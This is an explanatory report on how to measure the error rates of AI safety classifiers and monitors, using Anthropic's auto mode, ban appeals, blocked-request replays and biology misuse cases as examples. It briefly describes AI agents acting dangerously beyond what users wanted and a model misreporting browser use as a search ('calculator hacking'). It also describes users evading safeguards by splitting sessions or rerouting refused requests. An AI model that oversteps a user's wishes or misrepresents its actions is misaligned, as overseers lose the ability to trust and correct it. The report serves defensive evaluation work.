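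The low-scoring misses may also be the most worrying, because a jailbreak that completely evades the classifier will get a low score. Using a different model's scores to choose requests probably helps, since the same jailbreaks may not work on that model.

Pinterest draws a new weighted sample of content every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, and the system adds a small constant to the score so that no item has a zero chance. To correct for oversampling risky content, the system divides each result by the item's chance of selection. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views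 alone.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the average estimate barely changed, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score can also reduce precision. When they raised it to the fourth power, the sample consisted almost entirely of high-risk items, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because the few low-risk items sampled had enormous weights.

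*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines strata with score-based sampling inside each one. With 100 labels from a set of handwritten digits, this method estimated a classifier's error rate with about a ninth of the average squared error of simple random sampling. On another set of digits, however, score-based sampling without strata worked better than the combination.

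Even their rarest errors, at 0.44% of cases, were about 200 times as common as the missed requests in the invented dataset. With an elevenfold improvement like Pinterest's best result, 10,000 labels would be expected to find about 2 missed requests instead of 0.2. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, so the 5,000 high-scoring requests would get only 5 of every 1,000 labels. Reviewers looking for rare misses should label many more requests from that group.

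### Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions

Anthropic had very few dangerous cases when it tested auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code. Auto mode blocks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting files, rather than a user's requests, but Anthropic counts its errors in the same way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted.

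The first figure is quite precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The second figure, the share of dangerous actions the classifier misses, is much less precise. It is based on about 9 misses, and its interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic used the same small set to design the system. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The entire measured loss of safety was about 5 more missed actions. Anthropic also tuned the first filter on this set, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

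The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so a dangerous action that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set. This could matter a lot, because people overlook most dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

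In that study, auto mode would have allowed only 6 of the 143 commands that testers caught, a miss rate of 4%, but 110 of the 910 that they approved, or 12%. Its overall miss rate was 11%, so a test set made up only of dangers that people noticed would have understated the rate by more than half. The 52 real actions may have the same bias, although Anthropic's employees might well be more alert than paid testers working on somebody else's code.

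Planting dangerous commands gives testers as many positives as they want, with labels they already know. The drawback is that the planted commands may not resemble real ones. Auto mode's miss rate depended heavily on which dangers Anthropic used:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that employees refused or somebody flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
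| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |

Anthropic may have improved the classifier between the first two tests and the third, so the differences may not be due to the cases alone. The larger sets give narrower intervals, but only for invented attacks and planted commands. They don't measure how often auto mode misses the mistakes an agent makes in ordinary work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The comparison is fair only if the systems flag both kinds of session equally readily. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would look lower even if auto mode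 prevented no harm.

### Appeals and complaints

Users who appeal a block or click a thumbs-down button give the company labels at very little cost. But these users decide whether to complain, and their reasons may be connected to whether the block was right.

In the invented dataset, 900 of the 1,000 blocked users were wrongly blocked, so the filter's real false discovery rate is 90%. Suppose that 90 of those 900 users complain, along with 2 of the 100 rightly blocked ones. Reviewers who read all 92 complaints would find that the filter was wrong in 98% of them. If 30 of the rightly blocked users complained instead of 2, perhaps hoping to get around the filter, the figure would be 75%.

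Complaints are even less useful for finding dangerous requests that got through. Someone who wanted help with an attack and received it has no reason to report the answer. Pinterest has a similar problem, since some users don't report forbidden content they were looking for. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how often users saw forbidden content.

Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversals for each half-year since late 2024:

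| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in early 2026 as in the previous half-year. Appeals rose about as much, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or started banning a different mix of accounts, and we can't tell which from these three counts alone.

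Appeals also leave a wide range for the number of mistaken bans. If every mistakenly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The number could be even higher if many honest users opened another account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

Some mistakes never reach the appeals process. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI restored access to users it had incorrectly suspended and emailed them about their accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that the incident lasted less than three hours. A company's appeal statistics may miss a mass error that it fixes quickly, unless it includes such corrections in them.

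The result of an appeal also depends on who hears it. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews disputes about social media platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it was able to review (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). That is about seven times the share of appeals that succeeded at Anthropic. The gap is a good reason to have outsiders label a sample of the cases that a company's own staff have judged, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is too strict with appeals, because social media posts differ from AI accounts and the centre also hears from people who want a platform to remove something.

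### Who can read the traffic

An outside reviewer needs the company to hand over the material. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that it needed to settle disputes, and received two. Blocked AI requests would be even harder to review from outside because they were never public. Users can supply their own conversations, but that gives the reviewer another self-selected sample.

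Deletion also limits what the company's own reviewers can sample. For some business customers, Anthropic keeps requests to its strongest models for 30 days and flagged material for longer. A reviewer who opens those records in the third month may find plenty of blocked requests but too few allowed ones to estimate recall. The company needs to sample allowed requests, and get permission to keep them, before the 30 days are up. If customers with zero-retention agreements sent 200,000 of the million requests in the invented dataset, the labels would describe only the other 800,000. Law firms and hospitals may be more likely to want such agreements, so the blocked requests missing from the sample could be quite different from those in it.

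In 2026, Anthropic tried giving researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR a way to study conversations with Claude without reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each group wrote questions about the conversations, and Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. The samples excluded business and API customers. Anthropic also removed descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, though it shared most of the other results about misuse.

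This protects users' privacy well. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results and couldn't. But the protections make rare dangers hard to study. If 250,000 conversations had the same proportions as the invented dataset, 30 would be dangerous, and only 5 of those would have got past the filter. Those 5 could easily be excluded from the results because Anthropic drops any group of conversations below a minimum size, and it plans to raise that minimum substantially. Researchers could ask Claude to count the blocked conversations that looked harmless, but they couldn't read any of them to check whether Claude was right.

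## Working out what the blocked answer would have contained

A reviewer can read all of a blocked request but not the answer, because the block stopped the model from writing it. The label therefore depends on what the model would have written if the filter had let the request through. A filter that stops only dangerous answers can leave the same kind of log as one that stops only harmless answers, because both logs can be lists of requests without answers.

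### What bail decisions have in common with blocked requests

Criminal justice researchers have worked on a similar problem. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls the labels in such cases selective because the decisions under study determine which outcomes are observed.

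The problem is worse for some comparisons than for others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know if software could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. When the software rejected someone the officers had approved, D'Amour could check its decision, because the company knew if the borrower had repaid. When the software approved someone the officers had rejected, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record to check.

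AI companies are in the same position. They can test a stricter filter on old traffic, because the model has already answered the extra requests that the filter would block. But blocked biologists are asking for a looser filter, which companies can't test this way because the model never answered the extra requests that the filter would allow.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got around the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. If chance decides which judge hears a case, the two groups of defendants should be similar. The researchers can then have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and pretend to jail them. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80. In a simulation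 based on their results, they found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42% without more crime.

The method assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using information that isn't in the files, such as how a defendant behaves in court. It also gives no information about defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explores filling that gap by treating consistent agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. Extending this to filters without other evidence would be a mistake. If five versions of a classifier all block "What is protein?", they have probably learned the same error from similar training data.

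An important advantage of studying blocked requests rather than jailed defendants is that a company can send the same request to the same model again and read what comes back, while nobody can rerun a defendant's months before trial. The company can also rerun the filter, because a classifier's inputs are all on record, unlike a judge's impressions.

Replaying a blocked request can't show what the user would have done with the answer, such as whether the virologist from the earlier example would have used it to monitor animal viruses or to do something worse. Courts learn how released defendants behave, but an AI company rarely learns what users did with the answers they received. Replaying a request can therefore help reviewers who judge danger by the answer, but it helps much less if they judge it by intent or resulting harm.

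### Three versions of "without the block"

Before trying to recover an answer, reviewers have to choose which alternative to the block to consider. They could assume that the company had switched off only the classifier, in which case the model might still refuse because of its training. They could assume a model with no safeguards at all. Or they could consider what the user might do after the block, such as rewording the request or taking it to another company's model.

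Take the 100 dangerous requests that the filter blocked in the invented dataset. Suppose that the model would have refused 60 of them by itself, and that 25 of the other 40 users could have got an equally useful answer by rewording the request or going elsewhere:

| What reviewers imagine | What the comparison measures | Dangerous answers prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards at all | The combined effect of the classifier and the model's training | 100 |
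| No classifier, but the model may refuse | What the classifier adds | 40 |
| No classifier, and the user may reword or go elsewhere | What the classifier kept from the user in the end | 15 |

All three figures describe the same filter on the same day. A company deciding whether a classifier's benefit justifies its mistaken blocks should use the 40 or the 15 rather than the 100. The model's own refusals also affect the count of harmless requests. If the model would have refused 50 of the 900 harmless requests, switching off the classifier would give only 850 of those users an answer.

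Some evidence suggests that the gap between 100 and 40 could be large in practice. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors (systems that check requests, much like the classifiers described here) on 647 harmful requests from public test sets. Karne sent each request to the model eight times to see if it would answer. At a common threshold, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. A monitor can therefore have high recall even when the model would have refused many of the requests it catches anyway.

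Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. That seems a little too strong, because a model that refuses eight times might answer on the hundredth attempt, and a second barrier is useful if somebody defeats the first. The results also come from openly available models and test prompts, so the factor could be quite different for a commercial biology filter. A company can measure it for its own filter by replaying blocked requests with the classifier off and counting refusals.

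Estimating what users would do next is harder. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* advises developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused a block, so the next few messages from the same account may show whether rewording worked. If the user went to a competitor, the log shows only that they left. Reviewers can send the request to other models to test whether switching would have helped, as Anthropic did with eight weaker models after the Amazon report.

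### Running a filter without letting it block

The most direct way to see what a blocked answer would have contained is to let the model write it. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real traffic and records which requests it would have blocked, but users still get their answers. Reviewers can then read the full exchange for every flagged request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new Anthropic classifier this way on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. They report that it flagged 0.05% of queries, but they don't report how many of the flagged answers were dangerous. Somebody would have to label the answers to find that out.

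A shadow deployment lets any dangerous answers reach the people who asked for them. A company can accept this risk if the model is too weak to give much help, or if an older filter is still blocking the worst requests. But with an older filter running, reviewers see answers only to the requests it allowed, so the shadow deployment can show what the new classifier would add but not whether the older filter's blocks were right.

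Users also behave differently when nothing blocks them. Suppose a student asks six questions about viruses and the shadow classifier flags them all. If the classifier had been live, the student might have given up after the first block, or reworded the question and got past it. Six flags in a shadow deployment may correspond to one real block, so reviewers should count flagged conversations as well as flagged requests.

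### Replaying blocked requests

If the filter is already live, the company can replay the blocked requests offline. This takes several steps:

1. Restore everything the model had read, including earlier messages, files, search results and the developer's instructions.
2. Send it to the same version of the model, with the same settings and the classifier off.
3. Repeat this several times, because the model's answers vary.
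4. Keep the answers in a restricted system, where only vetted readers can see them.
5. Grade each answer for how much it would help someone cause harm.

OpenAI has tested a similar procedure on a large scale, but to predict how often a new model would misbehave after its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had the newer model write a replacement. Across 60 predictions, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

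Some predictions were badly wrong. One was for "calculator hacking", a misbehaviour in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. To find the cause of their largest errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The results should have matched real use but often didn't. Most of the worst errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

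A company that replays blocked requests should run the same check. It can replay a few thousand allowed requests, for which it already has the real answers, and see whether reviewers give the real and replayed answers the same labels. This test is stricter than the one Williams and colleagues needed to pass, because a reference label has to be right for each request, while they were predicting rates, where errors on individual conversations can cancel out.

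The number of replays also affects the label. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some request 10% of the time, four replays have a 34% chance of producing one and eight have a 57% chance. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight attempts. That rule makes sense for a persistent attacker, but it overstates the danger when someone asks only once, because the chance of a dangerous answer is then 10%. Reviewers should record how many of the replays were dangerous, so that others can use either measure.

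Replays are least reliable when an AI agent was using tools. An agent may make hundreds of calls to read files, run programs or contact websites, and each result affects what it does next. If someone asks for help finding a flaw in a program and the replay system no longer has the program, the model can offer only generic advice, and a dangerous request may look harmless. But giving an unfiltered model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the filter was meant to prevent.

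Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model imitate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model, trying to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Few companies will have all of these resources for a customer's blocked request, especially if the code was on the customer's own computer.

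A replay also usually covers only the next answer. That answer could be harmless even if the full conversation would not have been, because someone who wants a working laboratory procedure might begin with a general question and ask for the details later. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were studying ordinary misbehaviour in ordinary conversations.

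An "unfiltered" model may still refuse because of its training. Such a model is useful for measuring what the classifier adds, but reviewers who want to know how the model would answer without any safeguards need a version that developers haven't trained to refuse. That version needs strict access controls, because safeguards can be turned off for more people than intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use also disabled the filters for outside contractors.

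### Grading the replayed answer

Once the answer exists, one way to judge its danger is to write a rubric, a list of the things a useful answer would need to contain, and count how many of them appear. Cunningham and colleagues used AI models to write a rubric for each of their test questions about weapons and to check the answers against it. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. For example, if the unprotected model's answer met 16 of 20 criteria, another answer would have to meet at least 8 to count as harmful.

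This works well for its original purpose, testing whether attackers could get past a filter, but it doesn't transfer directly to replays. If reviewers replay a blocked request on a model without safeguards, the replayed answer is itself the standard of comparison, so it always scores 100% and counts as harmful. Even a vague answer that met 2 of 20 criteria would count as harmful, because the unprotected model could do no better.

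Reviewers therefore need a standard from outside the model. They could require the answer to meet a fixed number of criteria, or compare it with what an expert would write. For the uplift definition, the best comparison is probably the most useful answer a person could have found elsewhere at the time. An answer that met 12 criteria would then matter a lot if public sources met 3, and very little if they also met 12.

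Counting how many criteria an answer meets measures its detail better than its accuracy. A bread recipe with nine of ten steps correct but no yeast would score 90%. A long, confident answer to a blocked request could likewise be useless because of one wrong step, while a short one could be valuable because it supplied the one fact an attacker was missing. Experts should mark which criteria are essential and check that the answer is correct on those points, not just that it mentions them.

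Writing rubrics for all 1,000 blocked requests in the invented dataset would also take a lot of work, most of it on harmless questions. Reviewers could first set aside the answers that plainly contain nothing sensitive, such as an explanation of what protein is, and write rubrics only for the rest.

### Partial answers and fallback answers

If the surviving part of an interrupted answer already contains dangerous detail, reviewers can label the block as correct without a replay. If it looks harmless, they learn much less. Cunningham and colleagues explain that two answers can share the same harmless opening even though only one later becomes harmful. They trained their classifier to treat such an opening as harmless until signs of harm appear. A reviewer who reads three harmless paragraphs and calls the block a mistake may therefore be overlooking harm that would have come later in the answer.

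A classifier may also make the opposite error and block an answer after the user has already read the important part. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if their classifier flagged the answer at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. Reviewers should label such a block as correct but record that it came too late.

Even when the company has lost the text of a blocked answer, it may still know how long the text was. Anthropic bills developers for the output written before a mid-answer block and reports the amount, so a reviewer can tell from the records whether an answer stopped after ten words or a thousand.

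Reviewers can also start a replay from the partial text. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets developers send a blocked answer's partial text to the fallback model, which continues from where Fable 5 stopped. If reviewers did the same offline with Fable 5 itself and the classifier turned off, the result would probably be closer to the lost answer than one written from scratch.

The feature can mislead anyone reading the logs, because an answer under the weaker model's name may contain paragraphs by the stronger one. Even a fallback answer that the weaker model wrote alone is a poor substitute for the blocked answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% when it took the test by itself,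 which suggests that the diverted tasks weren't harder than the others. If a fallback answer is dangerous, the blocked one probably would have been too, but the blocked answer may have been dangerous even if the fallback is harmless.

### Changing the filter for real users

When a company loosens its filters, the model answers some requests that it would previously have blocked. Comparing the months before and after can suggest that those earlier blocks were mistakes, but does not prove it. For example, if blocks fell from 1,000 to 400 per million requests and nothing terrible happened, the other 600 may have been mistakes.

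Comparing the periods before and after a rule change is hard because too many other things usually change at the same time. When Anthropic relaxed its rule on vulnerability searches for Fable 5.1, it also widened the safety margin, because the new model was better at cyberattacks. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the new model, rule and margin. The biology update of August 2026 allows a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same, but biologists who had given up on Fable 5 may have come back and asked different questions.

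Traffic and behaviour also change even when the model stays the same. In the median category that Williams and colleagues tracked, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. An outside analyst comparing two months of blocks would still face the same difficulty.

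A better approach is to keep the old filter running after the change without letting it block anything. Suppose that in the new month the old filter flags 900 requests and the new one allows 550 of them. Reviewers can then read the full answers the model gave real users to those 550 requests. If they find 10 dangerous answers, the old filter would have been wrong about 98% of this group. They still know nothing about the other 350 requests, which both filters would block, just as the comparison of judges reveals nothing about defendants whom every judge would jail.

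A company could go further and let through a random share of the requests it would otherwise block. In the invented dataset, 900 of the blocked requests were benign or low-risk by Anthropic's cybersecurity categories. Letting through a random tenth of these would give reviewers about 90 real answers, along with the users' next messages, which no replay can provide. Because the 90 would be selected at random, they should resemble the other 810.

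The company would have to randomize by user rather than by request, because if every attempt had a one-in-ten chance of getting through, someone who sent the same request 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting an answer. The company would also need to sort requests by severity before letting any through, and it could sort some of them wrongly.

Random release is too dangerous for requests about weapons. Releasing the answers to a tenth of the 1,000 blocked requests would, on average, give 10 dangerous answers to people the company knows little about. Anthropic considers misuse in biology potentially catastrophic, and a better estimate of the error rate is not worth that risk. Reviewers could learn most of what they need to know about the answers by replaying the same requests, without giving the answers to anybody.

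Random assignment can still be useful when nobody is willing to randomise the decision itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, proposes randomising whether a human decision-maker sees an AI system's advice, while the human still makes every decision. An AI company could randomly assign users to one of two filters if it considered both safe enough to use. For requests that only the stricter filter would block, the answers given to users of the looser filter would show what the blocked answers would have contained.

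### Bounds for the blocks that nobody can resolve

For some blocked requests, none of these methods will work. The files may be gone, the agent's tools may be impossible to imitate, or the replays may give contradictory results. Suppose reviewers can't resolve 200 of the 1,000 blocks in the invented dataset, and judge 80 of the other 800 to be dangerous.

The 200 unresolved requests may well differ from the other 800. If most of them came from agents working on code that the company never stored, they could include an unusually large share of cyberattacks, or of ordinary debugging. Dropping them and reporting that 80 out of 800, or 10%, were dangerous is easy, but it assumes that they are like the rest.

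Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption. Reviewers calculate the result twice, first as if every unresolved request were harmless and then as if every one were dangerous:

lowest dangerous share = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%

highest dangerous share = (80 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 28%

The false discovery rate is therefore between 72% and 92%. D'Amour describes the same reasoning for loans, where the two extremes are that all the applicants the officers turned down would have defaulted or that all of them would have repaid.

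The gap between the bounds always equals the unresolved share, here 20 percentage points. Recovering some of the missing answers would narrow it, but having more experts reread the 800 resolved requests wouldn't. If reviewers found usable partial answers for 120 of the 200 unresolved requests and judged 15 of them dangerous, the dangerous share would lie between 9.5% and 17.5%.

Reviewers can narrow the range further by making an assumption and defending it. They might argue, for example, that at most half of the last 80 requests could be dangerous, which would lower the upper bound to 13.5%. They should publish the wider range too, so that readers who reject the assumption can still use the result. A company that prefers to report the simple 10% should at least state how many blocks it left out, so that readers can work out the bounds.

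## Judging the user's intent

A replay can't show the virologist's purpose, so reviewers who define danger by intent have to infer it from her words, her other activity on the service and whatever they can find out about her elsewhere.

### How labels change with more context

Suppose someone asks how the nerve agent sarin stops people breathing. The question looks alarming by itself, but if the same person asked ten minutes earlier for quiz questions for a chemistry class, they are probably a teacher. An attacker could also claim to be a teacher, and because that claim is so easy to make, it is weak evidence. An hour of lesson planning unrelated to poisons is better evidence, because few attackers would go to that trouble.

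More context can also make a harmless-looking request look worse. Anthropic describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each request seemed mundane, but the user also wrote briefings with Claude about routing goods through other countries to evade European trade controls. A reviewer who saw only a request for a price would have no reason to call it dangerous, but might relabel the whole series after reading the briefings.

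Some schemes are hard to detect even from a complete conversation. A China-based studio used Claude to play most of the people on a network of dating apps, while advertising that everyone on them was human. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was not visible in any single conversation. It was obvious only from the whole operation, in which more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 real ones in two weeks.

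Users may also split up a job on purpose. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building phishing tools, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions. Reviewers who read those sessions one at a time would probably struggle too. For biological weapons, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A reviewer is more likely to recognise such a project from an account's history than from one request.

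However, an account's history isn't always one person's history. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a suspicious message from one of them could count against the others. Conversely, a Russian group developing a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. OpenAI recommends but doesn't require that developers attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests. This would help reviewers tell people apart, but a reseller that wants to hide its customers presumably won't do it.

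In the invented dataset, the labels on the 1,000 blocked requests might change like this as reviewers learn more:

| What reviewers have seen | Requests cleared | Requests newly suspected | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | – | – | 150 |
| The conversation | 60 | 20 | 110 |
| The account's history | 20 | 15 | 105 |
| Facts from outside the service | 15 | 10 | 100 |

Reading the account histories lowers the total by only 5 but changes 35 labels. A company that tracked only the total might decide that the histories weren't worth reading. Reviewers should also record how much of the history they saw. If staff judge appeals with the full history open but judge a random sample from the text alone, the two sets of labels aren't comparable.

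### The biology cases of September 2026

The five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show that even an extensive investigation can leave the user's intent unsettled. All five involved working scientists who accessed Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

In one case in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that civilians would do this dual-use work, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

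It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, some with military ties. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developer had also built a way to route requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. A reviewer who saw only the blocked text would not have known any of this.

| Research | Evidence beyond the science | What the classifiers did |
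|---|---|---|
| Enhancing chikungunya virus | Military institute; platform built to evade controls | Blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Rented US servers; private email with an auto-generated username | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Reseller account; proxies shared with a banned account farm | Allowed a complete grant application |
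| Atlas of venom toxins | State-supported programme; unsupported region | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning toxins | National research programme; requests to keep descriptions vague in progress reports | Allowed most of the work |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". The scientists might not know either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. Reviewers who label requests by intent therefore have to decide whether they mean the scientist's intent or the employer's.

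Anthropic banned the accounts without settling the users' intent, which it could do partly because they had broken a simpler rule. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic also worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the chikungunya platform and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but the platform's operator was back within days.

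It also erred on the side of caution because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences. That is a sensible way to decide on bans, but it makes them poor labels of intent. If a company thinks that missing a weapons developer is 99 times as bad as banning an honest scientist, it should ban anyone with more than a 1% chance of being a weapons developer. Most of the people it banned could then be honest. Reviewers would do better to record the probability that each request is malicious. If they give each of 50 requests a 30% chance, and those estimates are sound, they should expect about 15 malicious requests, whereas yes-or-no labels would count all 50 or none.

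### How outsiders read the same evidence

Two former US officials who reviewed the findings before publication drew firmer conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, told The New York Times that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to make pathogens.

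Other experts thought the evidence was much weaker. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who points out that all the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement doesn't prove there is a weapons programme either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz would judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution and its funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme, little of which would be in a chat log.

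Koblentz and Weber may disagree more about what to assume before reading the cases than about these scientists. Weber told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. Someone who starts from that belief will be more suspicious of a disguised connection from a military laboratory than someone who starts by considering how many ordinary scientists work in those countries.

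Readers can't settle the dispute themselves because Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and research techniques involved. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained, fairly in this case, that nobody could verify the company's claims. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. But he told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

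Labels can change as people repeat them, as happened with another figure from the same disclosure. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential, without saying how many. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, refers to about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anyone who used that figure as a count of dangerous projects would be counting mostly harmless ones.

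### How much one sign should change the estimate

Reviewers can work out how much a suspicious sign should matter if they know how common it is among malicious and harmless users. Suppose that 40% of malicious users ask the model to disguise what they are working on, as the toxin researcher did, and that 2% of harmless users do the same, perhaps to protect a commercial secret. The sign is then 20 times likelier among malicious users. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds:

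new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For simplicity, suppose that each request in the invented dataset comes from a different user, and that the dangerous requests are the ones from malicious users. Among the blocked requests, the odds of malice start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20 ÷ 29, or 69%. The same sign means much less in unfiltered traffic:

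| Requests considered | Malicious, with the sign | Harmless, with the sign | Chance of malice before | Chance of malice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 blocked | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 10% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 in total | 48 of 120 | about 20,000 of 999,880 | 0.012% | 0.24% |

A reviewer who sees the sign in a blocked request has good reason to investigate. But a company that banned every user whose requests showed it would ban about 20,000 harmless users to catch 48 malicious ones.

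The absence of the sign is only weak evidence that a request is benign. Of the 942 blocked requests without it, 60 are malicious, so the chance that a request is malicious falls only from 10% to about 6%. An entirely professional-looking request shouldn't reassure a reviewer much if most malicious users can write one too.

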